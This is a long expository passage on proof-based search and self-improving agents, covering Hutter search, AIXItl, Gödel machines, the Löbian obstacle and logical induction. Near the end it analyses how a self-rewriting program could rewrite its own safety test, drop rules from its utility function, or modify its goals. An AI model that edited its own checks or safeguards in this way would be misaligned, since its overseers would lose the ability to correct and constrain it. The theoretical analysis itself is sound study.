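The factor of 5 comes from C's schedule. Once B has recorded the bound t_p(x), C finishes no later than its first run longer than the bound. That run is at most twice as long as the bound, and all the runs together take less than twice as long as the last one, so C takes at most 4t_p(x) steps. Because C gets only 80% of the computing time, this becomes 5t_p(x). Giving C a larger share brings the factor down to 4 + ε for any small ε, but it slows A and B, and both constants grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hutter wrote in 2002 that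 he could not reduce the factor further. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reports that the factor can be less than 1 + ε, but cites only a personal communication from Hutter and gives no derivation.

### Matrix multiplication

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, which is less than 2n³. Suppose this method is the specification. In 1969 Volker Strassen found an algorithm that takes at most c · n^2.81 operations, so Hutter search takes at most 5c · n^2.81, plus the overheads. This bound would hold even if Strassen had never published his algorithm, because it depends only on the existence of the proof.

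Hutter added that nobody knew whether any algorithm took only d · n² log n operations. If one did, Hutter search would already run within five times that bound, apart from a constant. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof, also formalized in the proof checker Lean, that no algorithm using only arithmetic operations on the entries is that fast. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that, by the main theorem, such algorithms need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Hutter's theorem is unaffected because it compares Hutter search only with algorithms that exist.

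Known algorithms now come close to this limit. For every γ > 0, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an algorithm that multiplies integer matrices in a number of operations proportional to n^(9/4+γ). None of these algorithms is the best, since a smaller γ always gives a better one for large enough n. But Hutter search is a single algorithm that scales as well as every one of them. *asymptotes in asymptotics* (Sheffield, 2023) had made this argument about a hypothetical series of algorithms with exponents approaching 2. Applied to Pass's series, the argument implies that Hutter search multiplies matrices with an exponent that approaches 9/4, the lowest possible. This was already true in 2002. The proofs existed before anyone looked for them, because each algorithm is based on a finite identity for multiplying matrices of some fixed size, which a formal system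 can verify by calculation.

Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Hutter had asked whether searching for the fastest programs on very large inputs typically produces programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. He thought Levin search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm all suggested that it does, though perhaps only because people had not been able to do better.

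### The cost of waiting for the proof

Process A goes through proofs in order of length, and there are about 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits. Checking each takes time proportional to L², and A has only a tenth of the computer. If L is the length of the proof about p, Hutter's estimates of the constants are

$$c_p = 40\cdot 2^{L+1}\cdot O(L^2), \qquad d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$$

A proof of 1,000 bits is about as long as 125 typed characters, and there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, strings of that length to search. If the unspecified factor in O(L²) is 1, c_p is about 10^309 steps. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 "do not even make sense within this universe", and quotes Levin's quip that only "math nerds" would consider 2^500 finite. Each additional character of proof multiplies the search time by 256, and a complete formal proof that a useful program is correct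 would normally need far more than 125 characters.

The other constant, d_p, multiplies the time needed to compute the bound. This matters little for matrices, where computing the bound takes on the order of log² n steps. But for some programs, the only way to bound the running time is to run the program and count its steps. The bound then takes as long to compute as the answer, and the factor of 5 becomes 5 + d_p. For such problems, Hutter search has a huge multiplier, as Levin search does, and also a huge additive constant.

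Hutter suggested several remedies. If the user solves the same problem for many inputs, process A can continue where it left off, so c_p adds to the running time only once. A better theorem prover could replace the blind listing of proofs, and AI systems that find proofs might now serve this purpose. This could make the wait much shorter for particular problems, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

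### Blum's speed-up theorem

A theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967 seems to rule out Hutter's result that Hutter search is within a factor of 5 of the fastest program. Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is far faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Hutter search does not contradict Blum's speed-up theorem, because Hutter compares it only with programs that have the required proofs. Hutter search itself solves Blum's problem, so by the theorem some program q solves it faster, for example in only the logarithm of Hutter search's running time. If the formal system could prove q correct, q's own running time could serve as its bound. Hutter search would then take at most (5 + d_q) times as long as q, plus a constant, which is impossible on large inputs when q is that much faster. So q is correct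 but the system cannot prove it, and Hutter's comparison leaves q out.

This exclusion is unavoidable for Blum's specially constructed problems. Hutter argues that it matters little for everyday problems, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove it correct and often prove a good time bound too. That is a fair description of sorting or computing the digits of π, but it fits the heuristics that make up most of AI less well.

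The restriction to provable programs also limits how much speed can be gained from longer programs. In Blum's theorem the faster programs keep getting longer, but Hutter search adds only a fixed amount of code to its specification. If the specification is the shortest program that the system can prove equivalent to p\*, the resulting program is within a constant of that length and also satisfies the time bound above. A longer program may be quicker on some inputs or reduce the constants, but no program with the required proofs can improve the rate at which running time grows, provided its bound is quick to compute.

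Hutter search cannot appear on its own list of proven programs, as the Dutch computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. If the formal system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that some wrong program is correct, and process C might run that program and print a wrong answer. A proof that Hutter search always gives the right answer would therefore also show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Hutter's proof of correctness uses reasoning from outside the system. This limit does not stop Hutter search from working, because the search does not need to be proven correct within the system, but it matters more for a proof search that can rewrite itself.

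### AIXI*tl*

AIXI*tl* applies proof search to agents. The letters *t* and *l* stand for limits on time and length. Hutter search grew out of AIXI*tl*.

AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI, searches through programs for agents instead of programs for environments because the agents worth competing with use shortcuts. Hutter considered and rejected a more obvious approach, which was to include only environments that a program of at most l bits can compute within t steps and then evaluate all possible futures as before. In chess, the resulting agent would outperform any program that examined every line of play by brute force in a reasonable time, but such programs play very badly.

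In each cycle, every candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and a number w, its estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. The correct value is the program's expected future reward under the universal mixture ξ if it keeps choosing the actions. AIXI*tl* takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Without further restrictions, a program that always printed a huge number would be chosen, so Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds the correct value, whatever the history.

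No program can compute the correct value, but a program can compute a lower bound on it. It can simulate some of the environments that fit the history, add up the rewards it would earn in each, weight each total by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the environment's program, and sum the results. If rewards are never negative, leaving out the other environments can only lower the sum.

The procedure has a set-up phase and a cycle that repeats:

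1. Go through all strings of length l_P, keep those that prove that some program never overstates its expected reward, and collect these programs.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. If one doesn't finish, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

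The set-up takes on the order of l_P² · 2^l_P steps, where l_P is the proof length in bits. Each cycle then takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of steps allowed for each program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, programs of up to 100 bits, and a million steps for each program, this comes to about 10^307 steps before the first action and 10^36 for each later action.

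Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits t, l and l_P. "Effectively" means that the two are compared by their claims. After every history, the claim that AIXI*tl* acts on is by construction at least as high as the other program's, since that program is one of the candidates. The comparison also allows AIXI*tl* up to 2^l times as much computing time per cycle as the other program, not counting set-up.

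A higher claim does not guarantee more reward. Suppose program P takes an action now that will let it earn 10 in the next cycle, and claims 10. In the next cycle P claims only 0, an underestimate, which is allowed. Program Q then correctly claims 1 for a different action. AIXI*tl* follows P first and then Q, so it earns 1, while P alone would have earned 10. AIXI*tl* does worse than a program it is supposed to match, even though every claim was sound and it always acted on the highest one.

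Hutter listed the problem behind this example as a weakness. The programs must be able to continue plans that others began, which he compared to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. He expected little trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, since one program can replace another between episodes.

Another weakness is that AIXI*tl* is superior only to programs that can justify their actions with high claims. In the earlier example with two levers, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives 1 in a world with weight 0.4 and nothing in one with weight 0.6. With one pull left, A is the better choice. But suppose that the time limit allows each program to simulate only one world. The program that recommends B simulates the good world and claims 0.4. The program that recommends A can claim at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so AIXI*tl* pulls B. Hutter doubted that,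 beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without some process of justification, but he conceded that it might be impossible to turn this justification into a good estimate of expected reward in a reasonable time.

Some programs may also make only sound claims but have no proof of this, or only proofs longer than l_P. Hutter also lists the computation time, most of which goes to the set-up because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program itself.

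Hutter expected AIXI*tl* to behave like AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grew. Without the limits, the highest provable claim does approach the best possible value for an agent with a finite lifetime. But the actions need not converge to AIXI's. If they always did, running AIXI*tl* with ever larger limits would make AIXI limit-computable, and Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not limit-computable for an infinite horizon. The most one can generally hope for is behaviour nearly as good as AIXI's.

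*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents other computable versions, which remove the cap on program length and describe environments in programming languages where every program halts. "More powerful" means that the agent can consider a wider range of environments, not that it runs faster.

### Proof compared with trial

Requiring proof lets a computer choose among programs whose answers it cannot check. A proof also covers every input, not just the ones someone tested. AIXI*tl* also uses proof to exclude programs with inflated claims, which a few successful trials would not reliably expose.

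The drawback is easiest to see where both methods apply. Suppose a 100-bit program solves a problem with easily checked answers in t steps, and the shortest proof about it has 1,000 bits. Levin search then needs roughly 10^30 · t steps, while Hutter search needs about 5t plus 10^309. Hutter search is faster only if t is greater than about 10^279, which is far more steps than any computer could perform. *The program is still there* (2026) points out that Hutter's result sets an upper limit on the time the best method needs but no lower limit, so it leaves open whether another search method could be much faster.

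Another advantage of trial is that a computer can learn from it without proving anything. In 1985 Solomonoff proposed storing the solutions to earlier problems so that a new program could refer to them instead of repeating their code. This makes the new program shorter, and each bit saved halves the time Levin search needs to find it. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, is a working system of this kind. It permanently stores each successful program. When a new task arrives, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half on fresh programs, which may copy or call any stored code. If the old solutions are useless, splitting the time this way slows the search by at most a factor of 2.

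Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. OOPS first spent about a third of a day on a personal computer learning a simpler task, printing any given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days it found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. It reused earlier code to change the probabilities of the instructions that followed, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber had helped by supplying some instructions specific to the puzzle. The trials established only that the program worked for up to 30 disks, while Hutter search would have required a proof that it worked for every number of disks.

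Proof also requires a formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. Hutter wrote that for poorly specified problems his theorem does "not help at all". There is no formal definition of a good conversation, for example, though people can still try a program and judge the results. AIXI*tl* uses expected reward under ξ as its standard, which is precise for any task that someone can reward. But to prove a claim of high expected reward, a program has to work out much of that expectation within its time limit, and a program that acts well may be unable to do so.

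## The Gödel machine: self-modification only after proof

Levin search, Hutter search and AIXI*tl* each use a fixed search procedure, so the enormous constants in their running times never shrink. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removed this restriction by making the proof searcher part of the software that the machine may rewrite.

### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine. Both programs and all their data sit in a single memory, and the machine runs in numbered time steps. A statement about the machine is therefore a statement about the values of certain bits at certain times.

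The proof searcher works in a formal system with six groups of axioms.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How memory changes from one step to the next | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless a jump is due |
| Rewards and costs | The value of inputs and the price of computing | An input of 11 adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | Which probability distributions may govern the inputs | Any computable distribution |
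| Uncertainty | Standard arithmetic and probability theory | The rules for expected values |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting code | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at time 1 |
| Utility | The goal | Expected total reward until the end of life |

The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as fetching an axiom or applying a rule of inference. Because these instructions never add an invalid line, checking a finished proof is trivial. One unusual instruction reads part of the memory and records the contents as a theorem. If the machine calls it at time 7,770,000, the theorem might be about time 7,775,555, because reading takes time. The machine can therefore use observations as premises, and it can find out what a program prints by running it instead of deducing the result.

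Probability enters only through the axioms, and the machine can prove with certainty a theorem about an uncertain input. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it proves that if specific bits have specific values, at some moment in the next 15,597 steps a particular input will be present with probability above 0.998.

The designer has to choose the environment axioms carefully. If they require only that the environment be computable, and the machine must prove that a rewrite helps in every such environment, it can never justify a change in its outward behaviour, because for any change there is a computable environment in which that change lowers reward forever. Every policy is Pareto optimal for the same reason. The axioms must therefore also weight the environments, for example with the Speed Prior, as Schmidhuber does for a robot looking for petrol. With a universal prior, the choice of universal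 machine matters again, as it did for AIXI.

### How a program can contain its own description

The axioms can describe the machine's entire initial software, even though they are part of that software. A finite string cannot contain a full copy of itself plus additional text, but a program can contain instructions for producing its own text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a one-line Python program. It stores a template with a gap in it, then prints the template with the template's own text in the gap, which produces the complete program.

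Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes the trick. For any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A programmer can therefore write code as if it already had access to its own text. Schmidhuber needs only the simple version, in which the software includes a routine that can reproduce the software. The proof searcher uses this routine to generate axioms about the initial state as it needs them.

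### The target theorem

Along with each proof, the searcher writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the machine. It keeps looking until it proves a statement of the form

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here u is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life, s(t₁) is its memory at time t₁, and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". The machine runs *switchprog* if the bit is 1 and continues as before if it is 0. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If enough time remains, the machine sets the bit, waits until after t₁, and transfers control to *switchprog*. That program may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

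If the machine carries on as before, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better one it would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 per step. Rewrite A would double its earnings but delete the proof searcher, so switching to A now is worth 100 × 2 = 200. If the searcher would need 10 more steps to find a rewrite B that earns 5 per step, carrying on is worth 10 + 90 × 5 = 460, and the machine should wait. If finding B would take 80 steps, carrying on is worth 80 + 20 × 5 = 180, and the machine should switch to A.

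Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem covers every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem. If the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be stated formally, running the current *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The short proof relies on the machine having only two options, switching now or waiting, where waiting includes all the programs it might find later. If waiting were better, Schmidhuber argues, the machine could not have proved that switching was better. It therefore never makes a rewrite for a small gain that would rule out a larger one within reach of its own search.

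The theorem follows almost directly from the wording of the target, so the individual proofs are the hard part. To approve A, the machine must put an upper limit on what its own search would achieve. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that the present one affects. Schmidhuber considers this one of the design's main attractions because it removes the need for separate levels of learning, learning to learn and so on.

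The machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Running the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it "may be easy to prove" that the change is worth making, whatever the exact benefit. Schmidhuber does not write out such a proof.

In another example, the machine starts with AIXI*tl* as its problem solver, which has a very long set-up phase. If pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward, and the axioms include this fact, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

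Some possible rewrites are more drastic. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend 10 of those years building faster hardware. If it receives no reward during that time, its total reward increases only if the new hardware raises its yearly reward by more than a ninth. If the best policy is to repeat one simple action, the machine might delete its proof searcher. It might even change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is good according to the present one. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine could adopt a bogus utility function that assigns enormous rewards.

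### The cost of the first proof

The initial searcher applies Levin search to proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. If a technique w has prior probability P(w) and would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most about 4f/P(w) steps.

Schmidhuber writes this as O(f), which hides the factor 1/P(w). If the language has 64 instructions, a 20-instruction technique has probability 64^−20, or 2^−120. If that technique takes a million steps, the search may take about 5 × 10^42 steps. A machine running at 10^18 steps per second would need more than 10^17 years.

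This is still a great improvement on Hutter search, which lists proofs in order of length and so takes as long to reach a regular proof as an irregular one of the same length. A short program can write a very long regular proof. A Gödel machine also has less to prove, because it needs to prove only what affects its own utility, while Hutter search requires a proof that a program is correct on all inputs, even when only one matters.

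A Gödel machine can later reduce the constant 1/P(w) by rewriting the searcher. This is the main basis for Schmidhuber's claim to have gone beyond Levin and Hutter. But the original searcher has to find the first useful proof, with the constant still at its original value, and the Global Optimality Theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do so within the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as extra axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to derive them. In the example above, each instruction that such a theorem saves makes the search 64 times faster.

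### Whether consistency is enough

"Globally optimal" is relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular machine would have done without it. Two machines that search in different orders may adopt different rewrites, both optimal in this sense. If the axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem, the machine never changes, and the optimality theorem holds trivially, however bad the problem solver is.

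Consistency is also too weak an assumption. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, but it may prove something false. Schmidhuber's proof moves from "the machine has proved that switching is better" to "switching is better". That step requires the system to be sound (whatever it proves is true), at least for target theorems.

A wrong axiom about the world can lead a Gödel machine to prove that a useless rewrite is useful. If the axioms state that a red button brings a reward of 3 when it actually brings nothing, the machine may correctly derive from them that it should rewrite itself to press the button. Observing the missing reward might not correct the error. Once the machine records that observation as a theorem, the system contains a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction proves everything, including that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber points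 out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble, since a failed prediction does not contradict an axiom that gave it a probability below 1.

The gap can arise even when every axiom about the world is true. Let F be a consistent system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. F cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" produces another consistent system, F′. Suppose a machine that reasons in F′ must choose between a payment of 10 and a search with no deadline that pays 1,000 when it finds a contradiction in F. F′ proves that the search will pay, so the machine chooses the search, which never ends because F is consistent.

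Consistency would be enough for this machine if it had a fixed lifetime and a fully specified, finite world, and if its axioms about that world were true. Comparing utilities would then be a finite calculation, and a consistent system with basic arithmetic can't prove a wrong answer to such a calculation, because it can also prove the right one. But Schmidhuber states the theorem for any formalizable utility function, and in that generality it needs soundness. Zhang and colleagues, who carry the theorem over to their own model, keep the assumption of consistency. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) analyses gates with a sound proof system and classes the Gödel machine among them.

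### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Even with sound axioms, a Gödel machine can miss some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves any target theorem. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) also cites Rice's theorem on this point. According to the theorem, no program can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Performing better than the machine's present program is normally a property that some of these functions have and others lack, so the theorem applies to it.

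Schmidhuber has two replies. First, Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events. Second, the machine does not need to decide every case, because it can act on the improvements it can prove and ignore the rest. Both replies are correct within limits. A finite lifetime makes the comparison decidable in principle if the world is finite and fully specified, but the calculation may take longer than the lifetime. For a realistic machine, lack of time is therefore likely to be a tighter constraint than Rice's theorem.

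Moser and colleagues studied self-improvement without a time limit. In their model, a gate must accept or reject every proposed update in finite time. A program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. They proved that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof constructs a program q that the gate judges wrongly. Suppose the present program p prints 0. The recursion theorem lets q run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1 and would have been an improvement. Moser and colleagues extended the result to randomized gates that err with probability at most 1/3, and to procedures that only have to pick one improvement from a list that contains at least one. They describe the basic result as close to a restatement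 of Rice's theorem, and they have checked the main proofs in Lean.

This result doesn't apply to a Gödel machine, because it isn't designed to accept every improvement. Moser and colleagues also proved that a sound gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the updates that a proof checker would ever accept, but no program can list all the real improvements, because an update is an improvement only if the old program scores 0, which it may do by running forever.

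This theorem doesn't establish that a Gödel machine would miss improvements that anyone cares about. If a new program scores 1, one can prove it by running the program until it prints 1, so the missing proofs all concern old programs that never stop and cannot be proved never to stop. The infinitely many missed updates might also include endless trivial variants of the same program.

Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for a different, timed score. If each program gets T steps and the list of candidates is finite, the gate can run them all. The program q is then harmless, since it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and could not finish in T steps. But a program can gain on the timed score while getting worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens every time. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to get any credit.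 Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail another. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. By its own standard, the gate is right to accept each update, and a Gödel machine whose utility function is a timed benchmark could prove each one beneficial.

Schmidhuber's most general defence is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, since engineers routinely improve software by trying changes and keeping those that work. The Darwin, Huxley and Statistical Gödel Machines are working systems that also relax or abandon the requirement of proof.

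### The Löbian obstacle

Some rewrites replace the machine with another that also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysed this case in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves building agents much like itself, which in turn approve others, like tiles laid across a floor. The *Tiling Agents* entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

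Suppose an agent takes an action b only if a formal system T proves that b leads to its goal G. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The successor may be much faster, so the builder cannot work out in advance what it will do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the need to allow for this the Vingean principle, after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The builder must therefore argue in general terms:

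1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b leads to G".
2. If T proves "b leads to G", then b does lead to G.
3. So whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The builder can prove the first line by reading the successor's code. The second is the problem. The builder must prove in T, for actions it has not yet considered, that

$$T \vdash \mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi$$

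where φ is "b leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Adding the negation of φ to T as an axiom gives an extended system that proves φ is not provable in T. This is the same as proving that the extended system is consistent, because adding the negation of φ creates a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the extended system is inconsistent and T proves φ.

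The builder can thus trust the successor about an action only after proving for itself that the action is good, which removes the point of building a cleverer successor. Adding the second line to T for every φ would make T inconsistent, because the case where φ is "0 = 1" would let T prove "0 = 1".

The procrastination paradox shows how such trust goes wrong. An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually. At each step it waits if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button, and otherwise it presses the button immediately. If it trusts its own proof system, it can reason that the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the current version waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

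An agent can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let T₁ consist of T₀ and the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. T₂ can be built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. But an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have at most a hundred generations of successors, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

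### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly resolved. In one method, parametric polymorphism, the axioms refer to an unknown whole number κ. An agent may trust its successor's proofs after replacing κ with κ − 1. Because no agent learns the value of κ, every generation can use the same axioms instead of weaker ones.

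A weaker rule requires the builder to prove that its successor will act only on proofs in T, without proving that those actions will succeed. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. But the builder can no longer prove in T that its goal will be achieved, and the rule gives it no reason to approve a successor with better axioms.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes avoiding the difficulties of infinite sets by defining AI systems with finite sets only, and argues that finite sets are adequate for a finite universe. Hibbard also proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure instead of proving that a system is ethical. In a finite world, exhaustive calculation could in principle settle every question, but a successor is useful because its builder lacks the time for such calculations.

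Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. In their model, the agent chooses a complete policy using the probabilities it had before making any observations. Every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same outwardly without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its entire policy at once and so has no later decisions to trust.

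Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for green twice, 5 for red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes with probability above 2/3 that the other press is red, it presses red too. To prove that such an agent won't want to modify itself, they assume that these failures do not occur, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

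These theorems establish little about a Gödel machine, whose purpose is to modify itself. Its utility function penalizes computation, so two programs with the same outputs can have different values. Logical induction, the 2016 method for logical uncertainty, allows a limited form of self-trust in a different way.

### How far the obstacle affects a Gödel machine

Löb's theorem reduces the number of proofs available for the machine to find. This does not contradict the Global Optimality Theorem, which applies only after the machine has found a proof. Schmidhuber's section on the machine's limitations discusses incompleteness and Blum's speed-up theorem, but not Löb's theorem.

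Many rewrites are unaffected. Suppose a rewrite improves only the problem solver, and the machine can show that the proof searcher will find the same later rewrites, with the same results, with or without it. The machine then only has to compare the rewards it gets before the next rewrite. It doesn't have to rely on future proofs being correct, because the same proofs occur in both cases. The machine can also add theorems it has already derived to its axioms, one of Schmidhuber's examples, because this doesn't change what the system can prove.

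Doubling the speed of the proof searcher is harder to justify than it looked. The natural argument is that the machine will benefit sooner, because a faster searcher will find rewrites sooner and the machine makes only rewrites it has proved useful. This assumes that what the machine proves is true, and by Löb's theorem, the machine cannot prove that assumption in general.

A Gödel machine can sometimes justify switching to a faster proof searcher without relying on anything it will prove later. One of Schmidhuber's example tasks is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, with a reward of 1/t for finishing at time t. If the faster machine would go through the same steps in the same order, it would finish sooner or, like the slower one, never. The machine can therefore prove that the switch does no harm, which satisfies a relaxed version of the target theorem that Schmidhuber also allows,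 with ≥ in place of >. But the argument fails if a changing environment could make acting sooner worse. It also fails if the new searcher uses stronger axioms, because the machine would then have to rely on proofs that it could not have produced itself.

### What self-revision can reach

A machine that rewrites its own code still cannot compute anything that was uncomputable before. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proved this for agents that revise their solvers, their tests and the procedure that proposes revisions. Let A stand for all the outside sources of answers an agent can consult. If the whole process of revision is computable with access to A, then any yes-or-no problem it solves on all inputs is also computable with access to A. This is because one fixed program can simulate the process by treating the changing code as data. Such an agent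 therefore cannot solve the halting problem for programs with access to A, however much it revises itself.

The theorem does not limit practical improvement. An agent can keep getting faster forever at solving problems that were already computable, and Schmidhuber claimed only this kind of improvement for the Gödel machine.

Lu also examined when an agent that learns from a teacher can safely stop consulting it. In one example, the agent must learn a rule that adds up a fixed selection of a number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules still fit, "add the last two digits" and "use only the third digit from the end", because the answer for 6 follows from the other two. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have left only one rule. If someone supplies a correct description of the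 possible rules, the agent can always determine when it has asked enough. But Lu proved that no general procedure can extract the necessary description from arbitrary programs, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. A Gödel machine similarly depends on its designers for correct axioms about the world.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a program that can compute any edit to any part of itself, with no outside help with its own code, must contain a description of itself and a means of carrying out that description. They also proved that a program built this way can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. This second proof uses a test that accepts every change and a rule that works through all possible texts in turn, so it shows what the architecture permits, not what a program with a stricter test would do.

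Zhang and colleagues' model becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine when they replace its test with Schmidhuber's proof check, replace its source of changes with his proof search, and add the axioms and utility function, so the equivalence is largely built in. They also conjecture that AI systems must cross an "introspection threshold" before they can keep improving without human help. None of their theorems shows that present language models are below such a threshold, or that crossing it would lead to steady improvement.

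If a program can rewrite every part of itself, a safety rule in its code is only as secure as the test that a rewrite must pass, and the program can rewrite that test too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an unconditional rule must be enforced from outside, for example by hardware that the program cannot alter. A Gödel machine drops a rule from its utility function only after proving that doing so scores better under its current function. This protects the rule only if the machine's axioms are true, and the axioms are stored in the same rewritable memory.

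## Probabilities for mathematical statements and for agents like oneself

A Gödel machine acts only on what it has proved, so it must ignore a rewrite of its own code that is merely very likely to help. Probability theory, the usual tool for weighing what is likely, fails here because the machine already has the new code but lacks the time to work out what that code will do.

### Why a Bayesian cannot be unsure of a digit of π

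*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss nobody has seen, and then only observation will help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they could work out just by thinking.

The axioms of probability don't allow this second kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty. They require that a statement be no more probable than anything it implies. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it too. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

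The standard defence of the axioms is that only someone who obeys them is safe from every Dutch book, a set of bets that a reasoner accepts as fair but that together are certain to lose money. But anyone who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't. Someone who finds that the digit is a 3, for example, can sell a bet on 7 for ten cents. Complete safety therefore requires knowing all the logical consequences of one's beliefs.

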